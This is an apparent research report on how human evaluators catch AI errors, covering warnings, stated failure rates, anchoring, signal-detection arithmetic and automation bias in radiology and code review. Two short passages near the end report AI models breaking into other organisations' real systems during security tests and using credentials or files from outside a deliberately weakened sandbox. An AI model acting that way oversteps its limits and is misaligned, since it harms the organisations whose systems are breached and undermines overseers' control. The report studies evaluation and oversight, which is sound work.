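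After their research, people were more confident in the model's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. Offering the later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people treated every claim they could confirm as support for the model's conclusion.

One of their examples shows how that could happen. The question asked which of two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral was better, and one suggestion was to research whether the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Both translations opened with the same words, so confirming their meaning might feel reassuring but could not favour either answer. Such a finding has a ratio of 1 in the override arithmetic.

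Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers. They were right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied about three times as much as those of the group without the list. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who saw the model's answers. Seeing the model's answer first may make the people who are best at checking it less accurate, though this group was tiny and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

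Everyone who judged the model's answers in these studies knew that it was usually right, and this knowledge was not enough to make them good at finding its errors. The studies can't show that the knowledge had no effect or did harm, because no group judged the same answers without it. Even a group without it would have had some expectation, since people paid by a company to evaluate a model may assume that the model is very capable.

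An overall accuracy figure can help people decide whether to defer to a model when they don't know the answer themselves. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on MMLU questions, people did worse when they had longer conversations. They suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. People may also have done worse in longer conversations because those questions were harder. Deferring in this way requires only a rough idea of the model's accuracy, but it catches errors only where the person knows something the model doesn't, which happens less often as models improve.

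### Experiments that varied the warning

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of a warning on 419 people, who each rated the accuracy of 18 answers from GPT-3.5. Half the participants saw a tag on every answer warning that it might contain inaccurate information, and the other half saw no warning. Six answers were genuine. The researchers had prompted the model to put subtle fabrications into six others and glaring ones into the rest. In one case, something white became pale violet in the subtle version and neon green in the glaring one.

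People who saw the tag caught 32% of the subtle fabrications and 57% of the glaring ones, compared with 25% and 48% for people who didn't. On average, each person who saw it caught about one more of the 12 fabrications. Both groups rated the genuine answers equally highly, so the tag did not simply make people suspicious of everything. The tag contained no evidence about any particular answer, so perhaps it worked by making people read more carefully.

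People who saw the tag also clicked "dislike" on more of the fabrications, but they didn't click "like" on fewer of them. A developer who trains a model on both likes and dislikes would get only part of the benefit.

This result calls for caution mainly because two thirds of the answers were false. People who read carefully found errors almost at once, and the warning that answers "may" be inaccurate greatly understated how often they were. Someone who sees the same warning on a model that errs once in 100 answers will usually find nothing wrong, and might stop reading so carefully.

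A mild warning had no detectable effect on people who searched mammograms with a computer aid. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, ran three experiments, each with 40 people who had no medical training. The aid drew a red box around suspicious areas. When there was something to find, the box was in the right place 60% of the time, in the wrong place 20% of the time and missing 20% of the time. It also appeared on a quarter of the images with nothing to find.

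Half the people in each experiment read praise of the aid, and half read a warning. The mild warning was that using the boxes incorrectly could cause people to miss a cancer. The strong warning was that the boxes were often incorrect and that people should ignore them. The table compares the people who read each warning with those who read praise.

| Warning | Images with a target | Targets missed, box in the wrong place | False alarms, box on an image with no target | Targets missed, box in the right place |
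|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Strong | 50% | Fewer | Fewer | No difference |
| Strong | 10% | No difference | Fewer | No difference |

At 50% prevalence, the strong warning helped people catch more of the aid's errors without rejecting more of its correct boxes, and their sensitivity (d′) rose when the box was wrong. At 10% prevalence, which is closer to most evaluation work, they rejected more of the false boxes but missed as many cancers as before.

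None of the warnings reduced misses when the aid drew no box, which is the situation most like reviewing an AI output that looks fine. The comparison with praise may also overstate the warning's effect, because some of the difference could come from people relying on the aid more after reading that they should. And an organisation can't tell a reviewer to "ignore the aid" when the reviewer's job is to read the output.

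How an aid presents its advice also affects how much people rely on it. In *The message matters*, people searched mammograms for cancer with a written message about whether one was present. They relied on the message too much, and more so when every image had a message than when only some did. A chatbot that answers every question is more like the aid that gave a message with every image.

In one experiment, telling people an automated aid's actual false-alarm rate increased their trust in it but did not improve their skill. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), Knocton, Hunter and colleagues had 70 people look for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. The aid was right on 83% of the images. In one block of trials it raised false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images and missed 22% of the mines. In another it raised false alarms on 24% and missed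 10%. Half the participants learned the false-alarm rate before each block, and the others knew only that the aid was imperfect and adjustable.

Knowing the rate made no difference to d′, but it did steady people's thresholds. Those who didn't know the rate reported more mines when the aid did, while those who knew it hardly changed. Those who knew it also trusted the aid more, even though their briefing overstated how often it raised false alarms. The script gave the rate as 24% of all trials, but it was 24% of the mine-free half, or 12% of all trials.

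Disclosure can also matter after an error has caused harm. Telling mock jurors an AI's error rates changed how they blamed radiologists, but this doesn't show whether disclosure helps people detect errors.

Help with a particular output may do more than a general warning. Saunders and colleagues (2022) showed people model-written critiques of AI-written summaries. People found about 50% more flaws with the critiques than without them, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). Nahar's tag raised the number of fabrications people caught by about 20%. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but one would expect critiques to have a larger effect because they can point to the flaw itself.

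### How many errors experts miss

Experts who know that an AI can be wrong still miss many of its errors. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), an AI system scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience scored the videos themselves and then saw the AI's scores and reasons. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, not copy them. The participants didn't know that the researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by two points or more.

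The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. Since everyone got the same instructions, the study can't show how much the warning contributed.

The task was easier than real reviewing in some ways. The experts had already formed their own opinions of each video, and the researchers kept only errors that someone could verify by watching it. Planted errors were also common. If only 1% of the AI's scores were wrong and the experts kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, they would reject about 22 correct scores for every error they caught. They would probably then reject fewer scores, and so catch fewer errors.

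The experts seldom changed their own scores after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% of their scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. But an expert who thinks the AI is wrong has little reason to change her own score, so the low revision rate is weak evidence that experts fail to act on errors they recognise.

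Radiologists' results are more worrying. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked 10 readers from the UK's breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The median share of these cancers that readers caught fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

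The AI also marked suspicious areas in 14 cases without cancer. With AI, the readers cleared 39% of the cases, up from 21% without it, even though these prompts would be expected to cause more false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that six of the 10 readers marked a suspicious area on one normal mammogram without AI, and only two did so with it. The AI had marked three areas on that image but gave them suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. Low scores may have reassured people about areas they would otherwise have flagged.

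The readers therefore flagged both kinds of case less often, which suggests that their decision threshold rose. Some of the change could also come from seeing the cases a second time, since everyone read them without AI first. The test set was unusual because the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases. Still, the drop in sensitivity is too large to dismiss, and the readers had long experience of the task.

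*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong ratings. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings they said came from an AI. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists got 79.7% of mammograms right when the rating was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced got 82.3% and 45.5% right. A short run of correct ratings seems to have been enough to make radiologists trust the system, as the experience view would predict.

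People sometimes correct an AI's errors more often than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second radiologist reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or another person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. The radiologists may have distrusted the AI, or its errors may have been easier to recognise. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

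### What people already know

Warning people that AI makes mistakes adds little if they already know it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). They found that 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does. Users and non-users were about equally aware. Nahar's experiment took place in January 2024, when a warning may have told more people something new.

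Most people also said they act on this knowledge. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to a question about checking, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes. This result is much more favorable than those of the experiments, but it is self-reported, and people can check an answer without finding the error in it.

Their descriptions of how they check help explain the gap. About a quarter compared the output with other sources. Another 11% checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which misses errors that look plausible. Some had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the AI, and others thought checking defeated the purpose of using it.

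Respondents disliked general reminders that AI makes mistakes and preferred advice to verify the results. Kelley and colleagues recommend that developers give clear advice on how to check results instead of repeating vague warnings. Some respondents wanted to know how often AI is wrong, and one asked the more useful question of which categories were more reliable.

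## Do stated rates anchor evaluators, and how wrong can the rates be?

An evaluator who is told a failure rate before she starts may hold on to it even when her own work suggests it is wrong. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means adjusting too little from the first figure one sees. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

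An evaluator is anchored to a stated rate when she has seen enough evidence to change her mind about it and doesn't. Suppose a briefing gives a failure rate of 1%, based on 3 failures in 300 test outputs, and she then learns that 10 of the next 200 outputs contained failures. The combined rate is 13 in 500, or 2.6%, so she is anchored if she still works as though it were 1%. Trusting a wrong rate at first is reasonable, because she has nothing else to go on. If the rate really is 1% and she raises her threshold on hearing so, she is following the threshold formula and is not anchored, even though she will miss more failures.

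A test of anchoring therefore needs a stated rate that differs from the true one. All the stated rates in the experiment with the letter Ts were true, so that experiment can't test for anchoring.

### One sentence of instructions

Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021), in *Great expectations*, changed one sentence in the instructions for a search task. The 84 students looked for Ts among similar shapes, with 25 shapes per display. They had up to 15 seconds to click on each T they found, and pressed the space bar to move on. A third of the displays had one dark T that was easy to see, a third had one pale T that was hard to see, and a third had one of each.

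Every display therefore had at least one target. The researchers correctly told 45 students that each display would have 1 or 2 targets. They told the other 39 that there would be up to 2, "meaning you will find 0, 1, or 2 targets". Everyone did 12 practice displays with feedback and then 297 displays without it. The table gives the results for displays with a single target.

| | Told "1 or 2" | Told "0, 1, or 2" |
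|---|---|---|
| Hard targets found | 82.6% | 70.3% |
| Easy targets found | 94.5% | 91.0% |
| Hard-target displays with a wrong click | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| Easy-target displays with a wrong click | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Average search time when they missed a hard target | 13.7 seconds | 9.4 seconds |
| Students who never gave up on a hard target before time ran out | 31 of 45 | 1 of 39 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in wrong clicks on easy-target displays (p = 0.07). Students who thought a display might be empty gave up sooner and missed more targets. They also clicked on fewer wrong shapes, so they may have required more evidence before clicking. The experiment can't separate the two thresholds cleanly, because without empty displays there is no ordinary false-alarm rate and no d′.

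The researchers tested the groups one after the other instead of assigning students at random, so one group could have been more diligent. That is unlikely, because the two groups did equally well on displays with two targets. The instructions differed only on whether there might be no target, so students in both groups who had found one T had the same reason to look for a second.

The gap lasted through all nine blocks. The data favoured a constant gap over a changing one by more than 12 to 1, for both hard and easy targets. Cox and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Their figures imply that the students who expected some empty displays found no target in about 14% of displays, compared with about 8% for the others, so the instructions would have seemed correct to the first group.

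This is not quite anchoring, because in the main task the students saw nothing that contradicted what they had heard, and a perfectly reasonable person could have stayed wrong indefinitely. The practice displays were the exception. A student who took "0, 1, or 2" to mean that a third of the displays would be empty should have been surprised when all 12 practice displays contained a target, since that would happen less than 1% of the time. She may have given this evidence too little weight or assumed that practice was different.

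The same loop could trap a reviewer of AI output. Suppose that 5% of outputs contain a failure but she is told the rate is 1%. If she has a d′ of 2 and counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, her threshold under the formula is 2.30. In 1,000 outputs, she then catches about 5 of the 50 failures and raises less than one false alarm on average. She has flagged only about 0.5% of the outputs, so the stated 1% seems to her, if anything, too high. She needs to find out about the failures she missed, and telling her to keep an open mind wouldn't help much.

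The experiment provides limited evidence about stated rates for two reasons. First, the instructions differed on whether a target was certain, not on how common targets were, and Cox and colleagues point out that a difference between two probabilities might have a weaker effect. Students who know that a target is present have a reason to keep looking that no reviewer of ordinary AI output has. Second, the harmful instruction was false and students given the true one did better, so the study is as much evidence for accurate briefings as it is against inaccurate ones.

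An organisation could come close to the helpful instruction by promising reviewers at least one failure in every batch and planting one where necessary. But the promise might stop working once the reviewer finds a failure. The students who knew that every display had a target found the pale T 83% of the time when it was the only T and 65% of the time when a dark T was also present.

### Radiologists who heard the wrong rate

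Experts seem harder to mislead. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011) had 22 experienced radiologists look for lung lesions in 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal. Each radiologist read the same images twice. The researchers told one group before one reading that 9 images were abnormal, and before the other that 15 were. A second group heard 15 and 22, and a third heard 15 before one reading and no number before the other.

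The radiologists looked longer and at more places when they expected more lesions, but their accuracy did not change significantly. The researchers had predicted more false alarms when the expected number was high and more misses when it was low, but Health Imaging's *Radiology* quotes them as finding no support for this prediction.

Reed and colleagues measured accuracy with ROC analysis, which uses readers' confidence ratings to measure how well they separate abnormal images from normal ones at every possible threshold. Like d′, it ignores where a reader sets her threshold, so the formula predicts an unchanged ROC score even if the stated rate strongly affected that threshold.

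*Can Prevalence Expectations Drive Radiologists' Behavior?* (2014), a second paper by Reed and others with the same design, reports hit and false-alarm rates, which are more informative. In *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* (2016), Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues did a similar experiment with 13 trainee radiologists, who watched 30-second videos of the inside of the colon and clicked when they saw a polyp. They watched the same ten videos three times without feedback, believing that each set came from a different population. In both studies, half the cases were abnormal, whatever rate the radiologists were told. The table adds d′ and c, which are rough because they are calculated from the average rates.

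| Readers | Rate they heard | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, group 1 | 30% | 87% | 18% | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Chest X-rays, group 1 | 50% | 92% | 27% | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Chest X-rays, group 2 | 50% | 93% | 47% | 1.6 | −0.7 |
| Chest X-rays, group 2 | 73% | 93% | 55% | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Chest X-rays, group 3 | 50% | 94% | 36% | 1.9 | −0.6 |
| Chest X-rays, group 3 | None | 95% | 41% | 1.9 | −0.7 |
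| Colon videos | 20% | 71% | 28% | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Colon videos | 50% | 86% | 40% | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| Colon videos | 80% | 75% | 40% | 0.9 | −0.2 |

Group 1's results look like a typical threshold shift. When these readers heard the lower number, they flagged fewer abnormal and fewer normal images, and their d′ stayed the same. But there were only seven of them, and they varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. Among the trainees, the drop in polyps found from 86% to 71% was statistically significant (p = 0.01). But expectation can't explain the drop from 86% to 75% when they were told 80%, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. Three of the five polyps were so obvious that almost everyone saw them, so the differences came mainly from the other two. Fanshawe and colleagues concluded that the stated rate had no large effect.

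Even taken at face value, these shifts are smaller than the formula gives for someone who believes the stated rate. A reader with a d′ of 2 who hears 30% instead of 50% should raise her threshold by about 0.4, but group 1 raised theirs by about 0.3. The trainees, who heard 20% instead of 50%, should have raised theirs by about 1.2 but raised it by about 0.4. Group 1 heard that 9 of the 30 images were abnormal but flagged nearly 16 on average, which is the clearest sign that the experts were not anchored to the stated rate.

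The stated numbers had a more reliable effect on search. In group 1, the time spent on a normal image rose from 8.5 to 11.8 seconds when the stated number rose from 9 to 15. In group 2, it rose from 17.0 to 18.3 seconds when the stated number rose from 15 to 22. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* compares the 8–10 seconds at the lowest rate with the 17–18 seconds at the highest, but those times come from different radiologists, and the comparison greatly exaggerates the effect.

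Group 3 comes closest to an organisation's choice of whether to give a rate at all. These readers spent 14.5 seconds on a normal image when told that 15 images were abnormal, and 18.6 seconds when told nothing (p = 0.003). Their searches were shorter with the stated rate even though it was 50%, which was accurate but far higher than any rate in ordinary practice. Familiarity may have contributed, since the readers saw the same images twice. The extra time brought little benefit, as the hit rate was 94% with the number and 95% without it.

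### Expectations without a number

Radiologists in a clinic know what kind of patient they are looking at, but aren't told how many of their patients are ill. In *Increasing prevalence expectation in thoracic radiology leads to overcall*, Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2016) used patients' backgrounds to create expectations without stating a rate. Their 33 radiologists searched 47 chest X-rays, 10 of which showed a nodule, and each read the set twice with different background information. The images supposedly came from people who had previously had cancer, visa applicants, or people with no stated history.

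Ten of the radiologists read the set twice, told once that the images came from cancer patients and once that they came from visa applicants. Littlefair and colleagues report that they correctly passed a median of 54% of the normal images under the cancer label and 70% under the visa label (p = 0.02). With 37 normal images, that is about 17 false alarms instead of 11. They found a median of 70% of the nodules under the cancer label and 65% under the visa label, a difference well within chance. Expecting disease therefore led these readers to raise more false alarms without clearly finding more nodules, though ten nodules are too few to rule out a modest gain.

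The comparisons with no stated history showed no significant differences, which weakens the result somewhat, because one significant finding among several comparisons is less convincing than one alone. Still, an eye-tracking study found an effect in the same direction. In *Does Expectation of Abnormality Affect the Search Pattern of Radiologists* (Littlefair, Brennan and colleagues, 2017), 17 radiologists read 57 images and searched for longer when the background information made abnormalities seem likely than when it made them seem unlikely.

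Evaluators of AI output also get information of this kind, so withholding the failure rate doesn't leave them neutral. A reviewer who knows that a batch comes from an experimental model, or from a product that millions of people already use, will still form some expectation of how often it fails.

The radiologists may have resisted false rates because they had years of experience to compare them with, whereas Cox's students had no experience with their task. The radiologists also had easier conditions. No reader heard a rate below 20%, and half the cases were abnormal, so even a reader who expected few abnormalities soon saw many. In real use, if 1% or 2% of AI outputs fail, a reviewer could work for hours without seeing anything that contradicts the rate she was told. The results are reassuring about experts who hear moderately wrong rates for common failures, but they provide little evidence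 about novices who hear very low rates.

### Stated harm

Researchers have tested stated levels of harm much less than stated error rates. In the experiments described earlier, penalties for misses lowered people's thresholds and a passage about the harm of wrong diagnoses reduced misses, but neither experiment tested whether people would stick to a wrong figure for harm. Radiologists found serious lesions more often than minor ones and missed more when lesions were rare, but they knew which lesions were serious from their training rather than from a briefing.

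By the formula, an evaluator with a d′ of 2 sets her threshold too high by ln(10)/2, or about 1.15, if she is briefed that a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm when it is actually 50 times as bad. Understating a low failure rate tenfold would raise her threshold by almost the same amount.

A wrong figure for harm is probably harder to correct than a wrong failure rate. A reviewer who learns whether each output was correct can gradually work out the failure rate. She learns the harm only if someone tells her what happened after a failure got through, and the harm usually occurs elsewhere and much later. A reviewer of clinical notes, for example, may never hear about the patient whose treatment changed because of an invented line. Statements about harm therefore deserve more care, even though the evidence gives no reason to think that people anchor on them more strongly.

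### What a failure rate depends on

An organisation that wants to state a true failure rate has to find the rate for its own model, inputs and way of checking, because changing any of these changes the rate. In the clinical notes, one extra prompting step raised hallucinations sixfold, so a rate from the vendor's tests may be wrong for a hospital that writes its own prompts.

The measured failure rate also depends on who checks the outputs, because a better checker finds more failures in the same code. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an unnamed security firm's finding that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 model found. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's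 results in scans for security flaws.

Even a thorough search can undercount failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

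Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because the wider pool included many kinds of test and training transcripts where a break-in was much less likely. A reviewer of security tests who was told only the second rate would expect far too few incidents.

### What zero failures can show

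A test that finds no failures seems to justify telling evaluators that a failure type doesn't occur. It rarely does. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A model that fails once in 100 tries would get through 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

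Estimating rates for separate failure types takes many more trials than estimating an overall rate. If an organisation spreads 300 trials evenly over ten types of input and sees no failures, each type has had only 30 trials, and its true rate could still be nearly 10%. Trials also provide less information when they resemble one another. Three hundred rewordings of one question are a good test of how the model handles that question, but they are weak evidence of how often it fails in general.

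The bound assumes that the checker would recognise any failure. If she catches only 60% of them, 300 unflagged outputs are compatible with a true rate of about 1.7%. A briefing could accurately state "we saw none in 300 tests, so the rate is probably below 2%", which is much more informative than "we have never seen this".

### When evaluators supply the rate

Most failures in open-ended text have no automatic test, so a person has to decide whether each output contains one. The figure meant to help evaluators then comes from other evaluators, who make mistakes of their own. Their flags are a mixture of caught failures and false alarms:

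observed rate = true rate × hit rate + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Specificity is the share of sound outputs that evaluators pass, or one minus the false-alarm rate. Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (hit rate + specificity − 1)

Suppose evaluators flag 4% of a model's outputs. If they catch 60% of failures and pass 99% of sound outputs, the true failure rate is 0.03/0.59, or 5.1%. If they instead pass 97% of sound outputs, it is 0.01/0.57, or 1.8%. The table shows how much the inferred failure rate depends on the evaluators' skill.

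| Hit rate | True rate at 99% specificity | At 98% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.7% | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 1.3% |

When failures are rare, small changes in specificity matter a lot, because nearly all the outputs are sound and wrongly flagging even a tiny share of them produces many false alarms. At 96% specificity, false alarms alone would account for the entire measured failure rate of 4%, and the true rate would be zero. It can also be hard to tell 99% specificity from 97%, because in a check on 300 outputs known to be sound, the first would produce about 3 false alarms and the second about 9, and chance could obscure the difference.

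Sampling error adds to this. If the 4% comes from 1,000 outputs, the usual 95% margin is about 1.2 percentage points either way. Dividing by 0.59 widens the margin to about 2.1 points, so the corrected estimate of 5.1% has a range of about 3% to 7%, even if the organisation knows its evaluators' skill exactly.

The same correction applies to the 1.47% hallucination rate in the clinical notes. If the doctors caught 60% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 0.1% of sound sentences, the true rate was about 2.3%. If they instead wrongly flagged 1%, it was about 0.8%. The 2.3% figure seems more plausible if both doctors could miss the same hallucination, since the senior clinician's review should have kept false alarms low.

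The hit rate also depends on the evaluator's threshold, which may depend on the rate in her briefing. The reviewer who was told the rate was 1% when it was actually 5% flagged about 0.5% of outputs. If her organisation uses 0.5% as the rate in the next briefing, her threshold under the formula rises again, and she flags about 0.3%. The model appears to improve with each round of measurement, though it hasn't changed.

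The correction can break this cycle, but only if it uses a hit rate from evaluators who had the same briefing. The formula recovers the true 5% with her real hit rate of 9.7%, but gives 0.8% with a hit rate of 60%, measured when she expected more failures. One way to measure the current hit rate is to seed failures that are about as hard to spot as real ones, which also provides feedback. Another is to have a separate group, with plenty of time and no stated rate, recheck a random sample of outputs. The sample needs to include outputs the first group passed, because rechecking only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but no misses.

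### How quickly a rate goes out of date

A correct rate can become wrong as soon as the developer updates the model. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*) and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). One of Anthropic's tests puts a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and checks whether the model uses credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, a more than twelvefold drop in five months.

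These rates come from a test built to tempt the model, so a reviewer of everyday sessions shouldn't expect either of them, but they show how much one update can change the rate. The table shows what happens when a reviewer's briefing is out of date, as if the two rates applied to 1,000 sessions she checks, with a d′ of 2 and misses and false alarms weighted equally.

| Rate in the briefing | True rate | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms |
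|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 39% | 305 | 85 | 67 |
| 3.1% | 39% | 92 | 298 | 2 |
| 3.1% | 3.1% | 7 | 24 | 3 |
| 39% | 3.1% | 24 | 7 | 107 |

After an improvement like the one from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, a reviewer given the old rate raises about 100 unnecessary flags but catches 17 more failures than one given the new rate. She would probably notice the problem if someone checked her flags and told her that most were false alarms. An outdated rate is far more dangerous when the model gets worse. If an update made the model much worse and the briefing still gave the low rate, she would miss 298 failures instead of 85 and see almost no sign of it in her own results.

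An update can make some failures rarer and others more common, so an old briefing may understate the rates of some failures even if the overall rate has improved. A briefing should at least name the model version and the date of the test. If an organisation can't measure the rate again after an update, it would do better to withdraw a low figure than to let reviewers keep relying on it.

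## Do listed failure types draw attention from unlisted ones?

A model can always fail in a way that no list covers. Suppose a doctor learns that a model sometimes invents facts and reverses negations in clinical notes. She will probably check for both, but the next note may put the right dose beside the wrong drug. The list might lead her to check only for the errors on it, so that she misses a drug error she would have caught without a briefing. It might instead remind her of checks she would have skipped, without making her worse at finding other errors.

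An evaluator is better off with a list if it helps her catch more of the listed failures and she still catches as many of the others. The list does harm only if she catches fewer unlisted failures than she would without it. An experiment can show this only if some participants have no list, and some of the best-known studies had no such group.

### One comment in a code review

Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, did include such a group. Their participants were 85 software developers, nearly three quarters of whom had at least three years' professional experience. Each reviewed one of two short pieces of Java code containing three planted bugs, two of them of the same type. About half the developers, chosen at random, saw a comment from an earlier reviewer that pointed out one bug of the matching pair, and the rest saw no comment. The comment worked like a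 list with one entry. The researchers counted who found the other bug of the listed type and who found the third bug, whose type was unlisted.

In one piece of code, the comment was about a missing check for null (an absent value). Reviewers rarely look for this kind of bug because they assume another part of the program has already made the check. In the other piece, the comment was about a kind of bug reviewers normally do look for, a corner case in which an unusual input makes the code return a wrong answer.

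| The comment was about | The other bug to find | Found by those who saw the comment | Found by those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A null bug | Another null bug | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| A null bug | A corner case | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| A corner case | Another corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| A corner case | A null bug | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

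Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. The comment helped a lot with a type of bug that people normally skip, and it had no clear effect on a type they already look for. One of the main reasons developers gave for missing the null bug without a comment was that they generally don't check for nulls. A list may therefore help most if it names the failures evaluators overlook, which aren't necessarily the most common ones.

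Spadini and colleagues expected the comment to distract developers from the third bug but found no evidence that it did. The developers do seem to have been susceptible to priming, since about 70% showed the expected bias in a separate test with flashed words. In both pieces of code, though, those who saw the comment found the third bug less often, by 16 and 5 percentage points. The combined drop was about 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 30-point drop to a 9-point rise.

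This null result therefore can't rule out a serious loss. The researchers had 43 and 42 developers in the two groups, but would have needed about 350 in each to reliably detect a true 10-point drop. They argue that if the percentages stayed the same in a larger study, the effect would be trivial even if it became statistically significant. That seems fair for the 5-point gap, but a fall from 82% to 67% would nearly double the share of bugs that reviewers miss.

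Developers who saw a comment still found more bugs in total. Of the two bugs left to find, those who saw the null comment found 1.29 on average, compared with 0.94 for those who didn't. For the corner-case comment, the averages were 1.05 and 0.96.

A comment on a real bug in the code under review is more vivid than a line in a briefing, so both effects may be smaller with a briefing. Spadini and colleagues also report no false-alarm rate, so it isn't clear whether the comment raised d′.

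### Experts searching for something else

People who worry that listed failure types draw attention from unlisted ones most often cite studies of inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on a task. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people watched a video and counted how often players in white shirts passed a ball. About half didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene.

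Drew, Võ and Wolfe later tried this on radiologists. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe the study in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*. In it, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty missed it, although more than half of those had looked straight at it. A second result is more worrying because it involved abnormalities that radiologists need to find. Of 50 radiologists searching scans for lung nodules, 33 failed to report a large breast mass and 15 failed to report swollen lymph nodes.

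These experts missed things they had the skill to see. But everyone in the gorilla study was looking for nodules, so the study can't show how many would have noticed the gorilla without that task. A radiologist asked to find nodules also has a narrower job than an evaluator who receives a list of common failures and knows to report anything wrong.

Hults and colleagues describe two other studies that are closer to a comparison. In one, neuroradiologists doing routine readings missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients known to have them. Two radiologists who were told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients, which supports the view that naming a target helps people find it. In the other, radiologists read abdominal scans after being told that the patients were either liver donors or kidney donors. They found 44% of the abnormalities overall. They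 searched the relevant organ more thoroughly but did not find significantly more of the abnormalities in it than in the other, so there was no clear benefit from the expectation and no clear neglect of the other organ.

Simons later tested whether knowing about one surprise helps people notice others. He made a new gorilla video with two other unexpected events. According to Science 2.0, everyone who knew about the original video spotted the gorilla, but only 17% of them noticed at least one of the other events, compared with 29% of people who had never heard of the original. Simons also showed the new video to an audience of vision scientists. The University of Illinois News Bureau reports that most of them knew the original, and most still missed at least one of the new events.

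The gap between 17% and 29% is what we would expect if listed failure types draw attention from unlisted ones. But Simons did not choose who knew about the gorilla, and people who had heard of a famous psychology experiment may differ in other ways from those who hadn't. In his paper's title, he claims only that familiarity "does not improve" the detection of unexpected events, which is the safer conclusion.

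### Stopping after the first failure

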